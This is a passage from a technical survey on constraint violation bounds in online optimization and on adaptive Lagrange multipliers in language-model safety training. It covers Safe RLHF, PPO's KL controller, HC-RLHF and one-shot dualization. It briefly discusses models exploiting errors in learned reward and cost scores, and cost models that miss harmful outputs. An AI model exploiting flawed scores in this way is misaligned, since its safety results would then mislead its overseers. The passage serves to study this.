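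For sets of general shape, their bound depends on the dimension, the shapes of the sets and the distances between consecutive sets, and they give no single bound that holds for all sequences. They therefore add an algorithm called Switch, which starts with projection and falls back to the exponential penalty if violation grows too large. Its CCV is of order √T·ln T at worst and much lower when the sets are well shaped.

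### Accepting more regret for less violation

A learner can also lower CCV by giving up some reward. Sinha and Vaze start with a problem in which the learner spreads probability over N experts, and losses and constraints are linear in those probabilities. For any β between 1/2 and 1, they achieve regret of order √(T·ln N) + T^β and CCV of order T^(1−β)·ln N, up to further logarithms. Over a million rounds, ignoring logarithms, β = 1/2 gives regret and CCV of about 1,000 each. With β = 3/4, regret rises to about 32,000, or 0.03 per round, and CCV falls to about 32.

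Expected reward and expected cost are linear in a language model's output distribution, so for a single prompt each of the N possible outputs could be treated as an expert. With 100-token outputs and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ln N is about 1,150. That factor is tolerable over a long run, but there are far too many experts for an algorithm to track each one separately.

To handle other convex sets, Sinha and Vaze cover the set with a fine grid and treat each grid point as an expert. The number of points, N, grows roughly like T^d, so ln N grows like d·ln T. Regret is then of order √(dT) + T^β and CCV of order d·T^(1−β), again up to logarithms. In two dimensions with 10,000 rounds, the grid has about 100 million points. If the functions are smooth, meaning their slopes change by at most M per unit of distance, a gradient method works with little computation. Its regret is of order √(MT)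 + T^β and its CCV is of order M·T^(1−β).

The trade is not always possible. In the coin-flip example, expected violation is at least √T/4 no matter how much regret the learner accepts. The grid bound is consistent with this because at d = T it exceeds T and is therefore vacuous. The smooth bound does not apply because the losses in that example have kinks at the thresholds.

CCV can also be lower than √T when the constraint changes slowly. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes a Slater margin and a constraint that shifts by at most δ per round. Its multiplier method has CCV of order √(Tδ) + Tδ, which is lower than √T only if δ is much smaller than 1/√T.

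### Two dimensions: area or perimeter

In March 2026, Balasundaram and colleagues proved that gradient descent with projection has CCV of order T^(1/3) in two dimensions, while regret stays at order √T. They say researchers had widely believed that √T was the limit for both.

Suppose a violation moves the learner a distance p, from π_t to the nearest point of S_t. Draw the line through that point at right angles to the move. All of S_t lies beyond this line, since otherwise it would contain a point closer to π_t. Let w be the length of the line inside S_{t−1}. The triangle with its tip at π_t and this segment as its base lies in S_{t−1} but outside S_t. In passing from S_{t−1} to S_t, the permitted set therefore loses

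area of at least p·w/2, and

perimeter of at least √(p² + w²/4) − w/2.

A narrow cut mainly reduces the perimeter, while a wide cut mainly reduces the area, as these values for p = 0.01 and D = 1 show.

| Width of cut w | Least loss of perimeter | Least loss of area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0062 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

The perimeter starts at no more than πD and the area at no more than πD²/4, so the perimeter plus 2/D times the area starts at no more than 3πD/2. Each violation of distance p reduces this sum by at least p^(3/2)/√(2D), whatever the width. With D = 1, there can be at most about 6,700 violations of distance 0.01.

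Summing over rounds, the total of all p^(3/2) is at most about 6.7·D^(3/2). Under that limit, the sum of the distances themselves is largest when all T are equal, and this gives

CCV ≤ 4GD·T^(1/3).

For 10,000 rounds with G = D = 1, the bound is 86, compared with 4,200 for the exponential penalty. Balasundaram and colleagues could not extend the argument to three or more dimensions, where the obvious counterparts of area and perimeter give bounds worse than √T. They conjectured that CCV is constant in two dimensions.

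### The conjecture fails

In *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (July 2026), the same three researchers, Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, proved a lower bound that rules this out. Their construction uses about √T concentric circles in two dimensions, each slightly smaller than the last, with about T^(1/4) points on each. Whenever the learner reaches a point, a new constraint cuts off a thin cap around it, with a depth of order D/√T. The points are far enough apart that the cut removes no other point. The losses then push the learner to the next point, which takes about T^(1/4) rounds because the learner's steps are short. T rounds therefore allow about T^(3/4) cuts, so CCV is of order T^(3/4)/√T = T^(1/4).

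If the learner could jump to the next point in a single round, an opponent could make T cuts, each with a depth of order T^(−2/3), for a total of order T^(1/3). The area-or-perimeter argument allows such jumps, since it assumes only that π_t lies in S_{t−1}. To improve on T^(1/3), a proof would have to use the fact that gradient steps are short.

In d dimensions the lower bound is of order T^((d−1)/(2d)), which approaches √T as d grows. Balasundaram and colleagues also report that Sarkar and Sinha, in *Improved Guarantees for Constrained Online Convex Optimization via Self-Contraction* (2026), prove that the same method has CCV of at most order √T in every dimension. This result removes the logarithm from the best general bound and makes the fallback in Switch unnecessary.

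| Dimensions | Lower bound for gradient plus projection | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant | Constant |
| 2 | T^(1/4) | T^(1/3) |
| 3 | T^(1/3) | T^(1/2) |
| 10 | T^(0.45) | T^(1/2) |

The lower bounds in the table apply only to gradient descent with projection. Some other method might still combine regret of order √T with constant violation in two dimensions.

A sequence of points is self-contracted if no step increases the distance to any later point in the sequence. *Ubiquitous algorithms in convex optimization generate self-contracted sequences* (2020) recalls a theorem that a bounded self-contracted path has finite length in any finite number of dimensions. When there are no losses, projections onto shrinking sets form such a sequence, because every later point lies in all the earlier sets and so no projection can increase the distance to it. The projection distances then have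 a finite sum and CCV is bounded by a constant, as Vaze and Sinha also found for problems with constraints only. Losses disturb this pattern by moving the learner between projections. The move in round t has length at most D/√t, so the moves add up to at most 2D√T, which is the same order as the new bound.

### Why language-model trainers use penalties

To project, a trainer would need a description of the permitted set that lets it find the nearest point. For output distributions, if KL divergence measures the distance, the closest distribution to the current model with expected cost at most ε multiplies each output's probability by exp(−μ·c(x, y)) and rescales. Here μ ≥ 0 is just large enough to meet the constraint. If the model leaks 3% of the time on every prompt and the tolerance is 1%, μ is about 1.12, which divides the odds of a leak by about 3.1. The penalised solution has the same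 form, so finding this projection also means finding a multiplier.

Projection is difficult because the weights determine all of the model's probabilities together, and no formula gives the weights that would produce the rescaled distribution. The trainer would have to train towards that distribution on sampled and scored outputs, as a penalty method already does. The set of weights that satisfies the constraint also has no usable description, and it need not be convex. A batch of scored outputs gives an estimate of the violation and its gradient at the current weights, which is enough for a penalty step but far too little to find the nearest model that satisfies the constraint.

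Even if projection were possible, a random batch of unusually hard prompts would permanently exclude models that meet the tolerance on average, because S_t can only shrink. After enough batches, S_t could be far smaller than the trainer intended, or empty.

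## 2017 to 2024: multiplicative multipliers enter language-model training

People training language models used multiplicative updates to set the penalty for drift several years before they used anything similar for a safety constraint. The researchers who introduced these updates presented them as practical controllers and gave no regret bounds.

### A price on drift

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples. Too many steps on one batch can carry the model far from the version that produced it. One variant of PPO therefore subtracts β times the KL divergence between the previous model and the new one. A single β rarely suits different problems, or even different stages of the same problem, so this variant adjusts β after every update:

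- if the divergence is more than 1.5 times its target, double β;
- if it is less than the target divided by 1.5, halve β;
- otherwise, leave β alone.

This is the multiplicative update β·exp(ηs) with η = ln 2, where s is +1, −1 or 0 and gives the direction of the violation but not its size. The change in log₂ β is therefore the number of updates that went too far minus the number that fell short. If β starts at 1 and ends at 8, exactly three more updates went too far than fell short. The constraint applies to each update separately, so a model can stay on target throughout and still end up far from the base model.

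Schulman and colleagues compared several variants on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs per task and scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The adaptive penalty scored 0.74 at its best target and the fixed penalty 0.72 at its best β, a difference too small to show that adaptation helps. A third variant, which has no penalty and instead removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than 20% in one update, scored 0.82. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) still uses the doubling rule, with a target of 0.02 and β kept between 0.01 and 5.

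Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the same idea to drift from the base model. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on a reward learned from human comparisons, minus β times drift. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different amounts of drift, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target for drift and let β vary:

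e = (drift − target)/target, clipped to lie between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β·(1 + K·e), with K = 0.1.

The goal is to maximize expected reward while keeping drift no greater than the target. The Lagrangian is E[r] − β·(drift − target), so β is the Lagrange multiplier of a drift constraint with violation g = drift − target. With step size η = K/target, the multiplicative update would multiply β by exp(s), where s = K·g/target. Ziegler and colleagues multiply by 1 + s instead and clip s to between −0.02 and 0.02. In that range the two factors differ by at most about 0.0002, so apart from the clipping, their controller is essentially the multiplicative update.

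The clipping matters when drift is far from its target, as these factors for a single update of β show.

| Drift divided by target | Schulman and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues | Exact exponential, K = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.02 | 1.22 |

In the controller of Ziegler and colleagues, one wildly wrong estimate of drift can change β by at most 2%, but doubling β takes about 35 updates even when drift is far too high. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) reuses the controller with K generally set to 0.2, which raises the limit to 4%. *PowerGenie* (2026), which describes a system that generates power converter circuits, uses the exact exponential and bounds β itself instead of the error.

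### A cost model with a meaningful zero

Safe RLHF uses a Lagrange multiplier to penalize harmful text. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually fits one reward model to people's overall preferences between outputs. Dai and colleagues at Peking University instead asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories such as privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt on each criterion. Annotators agreed with one another more often when judging helpfulness (69.0%) and safety (66.5%) separately than when giving a single overall preference (61.7%).

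The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model. The labels are needed because the multiplier rises or falls according to the sign of the violation, so a cost of zero must separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Rankings alone can't set that zero point, since adding 5 to every cost would fit them equally well. The cost model's training loss therefore includes a term that pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. When Dai and colleagues left this term out, the model's scores matched only 55.4% of the safety labels in the first round's test data, against 95.6% with it.

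The added term is a logistic loss, so if the cost model is well calibrated, a cost of 0 means an even chance that the answer is harmful, and a cost of −3 means about a 5% chance.

Dai and colleagues replace their original per-output constraint with an average one on the cost model's score C(y, x), with a margin d:

J_C = E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0.

A positive d tightens the constraint. With d = 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower. The paper's conference slides describe d as a way to overshoot the constraint. This margin makes harmful answers rarer but does not rule them out.

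### The update rule

After each change to the model, Safe RLHF updates the multiplier by

ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·J_C, or equivalently λ_new = λ·exp(α·λ·J_C).

This is the log-gradient update with η = α and g = J_C. Dai and colleagues estimate J_C from a moving average of the cost model's scores, which smooths out differences between batches but delays the response to a real change.

When updates are small, the rule lowers 1/λ by about α·J_C per step. With α = 0.01 and a steady violation of 1, λ takes about 50 steps to go from 1 to 2 and 25 more to reach 4, whereas the plain multiplicative update takes the same number of steps for every doubling. When the model is safe, λ falls more slowly as it shrinks. At J_C = −1, it takes about 25 steps to fall from 4 to 2 and about 100 to fall from 1 to 0.5.

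Later papers tend to overlook the extra factor of λ. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) describes the multiplier step in Safe RLHF as subgradient descent. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* includes Safe RLHF in a framework that updates the multiplier additively.

### Dividing the loss by 1 + λ

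Safe RLHF divides the combined training loss by 1 + λ, so the reward has weight 1/(1 + λ) and the cost has weight λ/(1 + λ). Because these weights add up to one, a high multiplier shifts the emphasis towards safety without making the model's training steps much larger.

If the drift penalty appeared only once, the division would shrink it whenever λ rose. Dai and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the penalty from the reward and also adding it to the cost. The two copies combine to (1 + λ)·β times drift, and the division leaves

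(r − λc)/(1 + λ) − β·drift.

Multiplying through by 1 + λ shows how this differs from the usual Lagrangian:

r − λc − β·(1 + λ)·drift.

Raising λ to penalize harm more therefore also increases the penalty on drift. In the exact solution for a fixed multiplier, one extra unit of cost divides the odds of an output by exp(λ/(β(1 + λ))). At β = 0.1, that factor is about 150 for λ = 1 and 5,300 for λ = 6, and it cannot exceed exp(10), or about 22,000. With the usual Lagrangian, the factor reaches 22,000 at λ = 1 and has no upper limit. Values of λ from Safe RLHF are therefore not comparable with those from methods that leave the drift penalty unchanged. The update for λ also depends only on cost, even though λ affects the weight on drift, so the training is no longer exactly a game over one Lagrangian.

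The two published versions of the paper differ in the size of the drift penalty. The conference version applies the penalty to both the reward and the cost with weight β, while the first version, from 2023, uses β/2 for each because of the later division by 1 + λ. Both versions list β = 0.1 and report the same main results, so it is unclear whether the weight on drift after the division was 0.1 or 0.05.

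### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, and produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3 over three rounds. In each round they collected new judgments, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained training. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the current model with prompts meant to draw out harmful answers (red-teaming) and added the successful prompts to the training set.

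| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting multiplier λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Limit on average cost (−d) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Weight on drift β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight on supervised examples | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Base model for drift | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 |

The tightening margin was zero in the first round. A violation of 1 initially raised λ by about 1% per step in round one, 2% in round two and 4% in round three, because the rate is the product of α and λ. The weight on supervised examples applies to a separate loss term, which keeps the model close to ordinary instruction-following text. The base model changed every round, so the drift penalty never measured the total distance from Alpaca-7B.

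On the evaluation prompts, annotators flagged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers as harmful and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Dai and colleagues also computed Elo ratings, which turn pairwise comparisons into a score. With human judges, Beaver-v3 gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness over Alpaca-7B. On the usual Elo scale, these gains mean winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

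These are large improvements on both measures, but about one answer in 41 was still harmful, so Beaver-v3 did not satisfy the original per-output constraint. The evaluation prompts included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, which made part of the test similar to the training data. The cost model for the third round misclassified about 14% of the answers in its test set, so a language model can meet the limit on average cost while producing harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe.

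The published training curve covers only the first round, about 300 steps. It plots λ, on a scale from 0 to 6, above a moving average of cost, on a scale from about 2 down to −6. Dai and colleagues use it to show that λ shrinks when the model satisfies the constraint. The limit on average cost in this round was 0, so an average near −6 is far below what the constraint required. At a settled solution with a positive multiplier, average cost would equal its limit, which suggests that λ was still higher than necessary when cost was lowest.

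Dai and colleagues chose among models from different training steps instead of automatically keeping the last model of each run. They used human judgments on a small test set and scores from separate reward and cost models to find one that was sufficiently trained but not yet exploiting errors in the learned scores. They applied the same selection to every method they compared. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results provide little evidence about whether λ and the model converge on their own.

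### Seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues tested whether adapting the multiplier helps by training models on r − νc with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. They had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 and below improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but those models still improved less than the one trained with Safe RLHF.

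This result is surprising because, in theory, a fixed weight should be able to match a converged multiplier. If the reward and cost models are fixed and training is exact, the adaptive run ends at the best response to its final λ, and a run that uses that λ from the start has the same best response. The best fixed weight may not have been in the grid, and perhaps lies between 2 and 5. Training is also far from exact, so it may help to put a high weight on safety early and a lower one later, which a fixed weight cannot do.

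A difference in the drift penalty could also have contributed. The formula for the fixed-weight runs does not divide by 1 + ν. If those runs used the ordinary drift penalty with β = 0.1, then drift at ν = 5 had only a sixth of the weight, relative to reward and cost, that it has in Safe RLHF at λ = 5. The models with high fixed weights would then have been freer to move towards extreme answers for a reason unrelated to adaptation. A cleaner test would divide both losses in the same way and include a run with ν fixed at the average λ of the adaptive run.

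A well-chosen fixed weight could match the adaptive multiplier, but it is harder to choose. The trainer has to search for it because its effect depends on the scales of two learned models. With the adaptive multiplier, the trainer instead sets a limit on average cost, which can be roughly interpreted in terms of harmful answers.

### What the experiment leaves unseparated

Any of the changes made over the three rounds could account for part of the fall from 53.08% to 2.45%. The later rounds had red-teaming prompts, new human judgments, new reward and cost models, a stricter cost limit, a larger step size and less weight on supervised examples. Dai and colleagues report that red-teaming helped make the models more harmless, but they do not measure by how much. They attribute the third round's emphasis on helpfulness to the multiplier, but the published curve of λ does not extend to that round.

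They did isolate two of the design choices. Conventional RLHF, trained on a single overall preference over the first round's answers, noticeably improved helpfulness but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Replacing the cost model with a safety classifier's raw scores also improved harmlessness much less. Both tests support the separate, two-part cost model.

Dai and colleagues did not compare their update rule with an additive or plain multiplicative one, so their results are at most evidence for an adaptive multiplier, not for the log-gradient form. The comparison would have cost little relative to the rest of the project. One round of training took 10 to 20 hours on eight GPUs and could have reused the same reward and cost models, whereas the human annotation cost about $70,000.

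### The rules that later methods adopted

Later methods for constrained training adopted Safe RLHF's formulation more often than its multiplicative update rule. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* reuses reward and cost models released by the Safe RLHF group, but updates the multiplier additively, by projected gradient ascent. Its experiment fine-tunes a model with only 70 million parameters. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* also updates the multiplier additively, with an extra step that anticipates the next gradient.

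Du and colleagues keep an adaptive multiplier but drop the separate reward and cost models. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without first fitting a reward model. Their method trains one model on helpfulness preferences, then uses it to supply reward information while training a second on harmlessness preferences. It requires training two models instead of the three in Safe RLHF.

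Others stopped adapting the multiplier during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) works like Safe RLHF but replaces λ with a fixed weight on the positive part of the cost. Huang, Li and colleagues argue in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that iterative training is unstable, so they solve for the multiplier before training the model.

Some trainers bound the multiplier by expressing it through another variable, which can slow it down as the log-gradient rule does. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) kept their multipliers between −1 and 1 with the tanh function, which flattens out near those limits. The later paper found that this left multipliers high for too long after the model had met its constraints, and replaced tanh with simple clipping.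 The delay occurs because, by the chain rule, a gradient step on the variable inside tanh moves a multiplier μ by about (1 − μ²)² times the additive step. At μ = 0.9, the multiplier therefore moves 28 times more slowly than at zero.

Safe RLHF also lacked a proof that the trained model meets its constraint, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly criticizes existing approaches as validated only by experiment, and proves convergence for two new algorithms that adjust the model and the multiplier together. The new algorithms don't need a fitted reward model and allow conversations of any length, whereas Safe RLHF trains on single exchanges.

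## How far a given tolerance moves the model from its base

If a run settles and training is exact, it ends at the best model for its final multiplier, regardless of the rule used to update the multiplier. A trainer can use the formula for that model to calculate the multiplier that a given tolerance requires, along with the resulting drift from the base model and loss of reward.

### The reweighted base model

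At a fixed multiplier λ, the best model is the base model with the reweighting described at the start:

π_λ(y|x) = π_base(y|x)·exp((r(x, y) − λ·c(x, y))/β) / Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take logarithms, which gives r − λc = β·ln(π_λ/π_base) + β·ln Z_λ. Putting this into the objective for one prompt, E_π[r − λc] − β·KL(π ‖ π_base), leaves

β·ln Z_λ(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_λ).

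The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π_λ. So π_λ is the unique optimum, and any other model's objective value is lower by β times its divergence from π_λ. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) instead derives the same kind of formula using a Lagrange multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one.

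Averaging over prompts and restoring the tolerance gives the dual function in closed form, as Huang and colleagues show:

D(λ) = β·E[ln Z_λ(x)] + λε.

Let C be the expected cost of π_λ, and let V be the variance of cost among its outputs to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The derivative of β·ln Z_λ, averaged over prompts, is −C, and its second derivative is V/β. Hence

dC/dλ = −V/β.

Expected cost falls fastest when outputs for the same prompt differ a lot in cost. On a prompt where the base model always violates the constraint, every output has the same cost, so reweighting cannot reduce violations.

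The drift of π_λ is the average of (r − λc)/β − ln Z_λ over its own outputs. Differentiating gives

d(drift)/dλ = (λV − Cov)/β²,

where Cov is the covariance of reward and cost among outputs to the same prompt, again averaged over prompts. With constant reward the covariance is zero, and drift grows at rate λV/β².

These two rates also show how reducing expected cost affects J, the expected reward minus β times drift. Expected reward changes at rate −Cov/β, so J falls at rate λV/β. Expected cost falls at rate V/β, so reducing it by one further unit lowers J by λ.

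### A base model that violates 10% of the time

Suppose that the base model violates a yes-or-no constraint in 10% of its outputs on every prompt, that reward is constant, and that β = 1. The odds of a violation are then 1 to 9, and a multiplier of λ divides them by exp(λ). At a tolerance of 1% the odds must be 1 to 99, so exp(λ) = 11. If q is the new violation rate, drift is

q·ln(q/0.1) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/0.9).

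| Violation rate | Multiplier needed | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 2.40 | 0.071 |
| 0.1% | 4.71 | 0.100 |
| 0 | Infinite | 0.105 |

Each tenfold cut in the tolerance adds about 2.3 to the multiplier, which grows without bound, but drift never exceeds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. In the limit, the model is the base model with all violating outputs removed and the remaining outputs made more likely by a factor of 1/0.9. Raising the multiplier adds little drift once violations are rare, because the variance q(1 − q) shrinks faster than λ grows. A tolerance of 1% produces about two thirds of the drift that a tolerance of zero would.

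The multiplier also depends on β, but drift in this example does not. At β = 0.1, a 1% tolerance requires a multiplier of only 0.24 and gives the same model.

This example also gives a tighter limit on the multiplier at a 1% tolerance than the earlier limit of 50. That limit came from comparing the best permitted model with one that refuses every request and loses 0.5 in J. If the safe alternative is instead the base model with violations removed, the loss is 0.034, and the same formula limits the multiplier to 3.4, fairly close to the true 2.40.

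Drift depends heavily on which prompts cause the violations. Suppose the base model violates 99% of the time on one prompt in ten and never on the others. Its overall rate is 9.9%, almost the same as before. To bring the overall rate down to 1%, the model must violate only 10% of the time on the bad prompts. This requires a multiplier of 6.79 and an average drift of 0.38, more than five times the drift needed when violations are spread evenly. Removing every violation requires a drift of 0.46. If the base model violated every time on those prompts, no finite drift would reach either target.

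### When the reward favours violations

A reward model may score violating outputs higher, for instance because people rate a complete answer above a refusal. If each violating output earns a bonus ρ, its weight contains the factor exp((ρ − λ)/β), so the multiplier λ must rise by exactly ρ to give the same model as without the bonus.

With β = 1 and ρ = 2, a tolerance of 1% therefore needs a multiplier of 4.40 instead of 2.40, but drift is still 0.071. Without the constraint, this reward would lead the model to violate in 45% of its outputs, with a drift of 0.41, more than five times as large. Raising the multiplier from 0 to 2 cancels the bonus and brings the model back to its base. Raising it further moves the model away from the base in the other direction.

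A large multiplier can therefore mean that the tolerance is tiny, that the reward strongly favours violations, or that the rewards are large numbers. None of these implies large drift from the base model, so a trainer who cares about drift has to measure it directly. In real training the reward also distinguishes between permitted outputs, which causes drift unrelated to the constraint.

### What a tightening margin costs

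A trainer who tightens the constraint by a margin d gives up some of J. The first unit of expected cost removed has a price of λ*, the multiplier at the original tolerance, and the price rises as the tolerance shrinks. For a small margin,

loss in J ≈ λ*·d + β·d²/(2V).

In the example with constant reward, a margin of 0.004 lowers the target from 1% to 0.6%. The multiplier rises from 2.40 to 2.91 and drift from 0.071 to 0.082. Since β = 1 and reward does not change, J falls by about 0.011. If violating outputs earn a bonus of 2, the margin also lowers expected reward by 0.008, so J falls by about 0.019 in total. Even a margin of 0.01, which removes every violation and makes the multiplier infinite, lowers J by only 0.034 without the bonus and 0.054 with it.

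The margin has little downside here because the base model already produces safe outputs 90% of the time. The downside is larger where safe outputs are rare, as on the bad prompts above, or where they earn much less reward. No model can satisfy a constraint tightened by more than the Slater margin.

### What the margin buys when the cost model is wrong

If the learned cost model underestimates the expected cost of the finished model's outputs by at most d, a margin of d guarantees that the true constraint holds. The bound d must hold on the finished model's outputs, which may differ from the outputs used to test the cost model.

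Suppose that in the 10% example the cost model misses one violation in twenty, at random. With constant reward and no margin, training brings the measured rate to 1%, but the true rate is 1.55%. A margin of 0.0055 brings the true rate down to 1%. If the cost model misses one violation in ten, no margin can bring the true rate down to 1%, because even after training removes every detected violation, the missed ones make up 1.1% of the remaining outputs.

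A reward for violations makes this much worse. With a bonus of 2, training makes each violation that the cost model misses exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely relative to a safe output, and the multiplier does nothing to offset this. If the cost model misses one violation in twenty, the finished model violates the constraint in at least 3.9% of its outputs, however large the margin.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an extreme case with two actions. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the unsafe one has a reward and cost of 1. The cost model predicts a cost of 0 for both, so the agent always chooses the unsafe action. Even if the trainer updates the multiplier from real costs, the multiplier keeps rising without changing the agent's choice, because it multiplies a predicted cost of 0.

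Huang and colleagues prove a limit on such failures that depends on how far the model has moved. They require the model to improve on its base by a chosen amount of safety, measured as the negative of cost. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the learned score when it compares two base-model outputs to the same prompt, and let M be the average of (π/π_base)² over base-model outputs. With the accuracy assumption holding, the true improvement falls short of the required one by at most

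(1 + √M)·e/√2.

For the model at 1% violations, M is 1.09 and the limit is about 1.4 times e. If half of a model's outputs are of a kind that the base model produces once in a thousand, M is about 250 and the limit is about 12 times e. A given margin is therefore more reliable when the model stays near the base model, because the cost model's accuracy on base outputs is then more informative.

The bound is too loose to set a margin in practice. In the example, a cost model that misses one violation in twenty has an e of about 0.1. With constant reward, the bound then allows a shortfall of 0.14, which is more than the base model's violation rate.

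A margin can also guard against sampling error, where the cost model is taken as correct but a finite batch gives a misleading average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* sets such a margin by formula. Its method, HC-RLHF, adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to the average cost during training:

4·t/√(batch size) + 2·t/√(size of test set),

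where t is the usual factor from Student's t-test. After training, HC-RLHF tests the model on held-out prompts and returns it only if an upper confidence limit on its average cost is acceptable. Otherwise it returns no model. With a batch of 64, a test set of 4,000 and a permitted failure probability of 10%, the margin is about 0.69 standard deviations, nearly all of it due to the small batch. The final test itself needs a margin of only 0.02.

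In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model, meaning one whose average score from the learned cost model was above zero. Thirty successes are just enough to put the failure probability below 10% with 95% confidence. Another experiment tested five limits on average cost, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12, but each method had only one run per limit.

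The proof assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts, and it does not cover errors in the cost model. The published algorithm compares the test result with zero instead of the chosen limit, so as written it cannot certify a limit stricter than zero.

### Finding the multiplier before training

The closed form of the dual function makes it possible to find the right multiplier without training a model. Huang and colleagues call their method one-shot because it then trains the language model only once:

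1. Sample many outputs per prompt from the base model and score each for reward and cost.
2. For a trial multiplier, weight each output by exp((r − λc)/β), normalised within its prompt. The weighted average of the costs estimates the expected cost of π_λ.
3. Raise λ if this estimate exceeds the limit, lower it otherwise, and repeat until D(λ) reaches its minimum.
4. Train the model on r − λ*c with λ* fixed.

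Steps 2 and 3 reuse the same scores, so trying another tolerance or β takes almost no extra compute. The dual function has a unique minimum unless some combination of the constraints has the same value for every output to a given prompt.

For the training step, Huang and colleagues use DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. They randomly label one answer in each pair as preferred, with a probability that depends on the gap in r − λ*c between the two answers. *BSO* (2026) objects that one-shot dualization needs separate reward and cost models to build this training data. That applies to the main version, MoCAN, but not to a second version, PECAN, which trains one model on helpfulness preferences and another on safety preferences, and uses their log-probabilities relative to the base model as scores. PECAN performed slightly worse, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to less accurate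 scores.

MoCAN was tested on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B at β = 0.1, with the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. The dual step used 1,000 prompts with 128 outputs each. The table compares the predicted gain in average safety score over the base model with the gain achieved on test prompts.

| Multiplier | Predicted gain | Achieved gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
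| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

The prediction lies within the interval in six of the eight cases, and in the other two the model was safer than predicted. At a multiplier of 0.10, training made the model less safe than its base. The multiplier has to reach about a third just to cancel the reward's bias toward unsafe answers, which acts like the bonus ρ in the example. Raising the multiplier also has less effect as the variance of cost shrinks. An increase from 0.50 to 0.75 adds 1.62 to the predicted gain, while an increase from 1.25 to 2.00 adds only 0.85.

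Despite the close match, the trained model may differ from the exact reweighted model. At λ = 0.75 and β = 0.1, one unit of cost changes an output's weight by a factor of about 1,800, so a few of the 128 samples can carry nearly all the weight. The prediction cannot exceed the score of the safest sample, whereas the exact model could favour safer answers that the base model produces once in a million. Huang and colleagues found that using fewer than about 100 outputs per prompt made the multipliers too high, particularly for strict limits. The number of prompts mattered less, and results were stable from about 600 prompts.

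The predictions and the measurements also came from the same cost model, so the table does not capture harm that the cost model misses. In separate comparisons judged by GPT-4, MoCAN was the safest of the methods tested at any given level of helpfulness.

Training took about 15 hours per model on one GPU. Huang and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours for Safe RLHF, extrapolating from another method because Dai and colleagues reported no comparable figure. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

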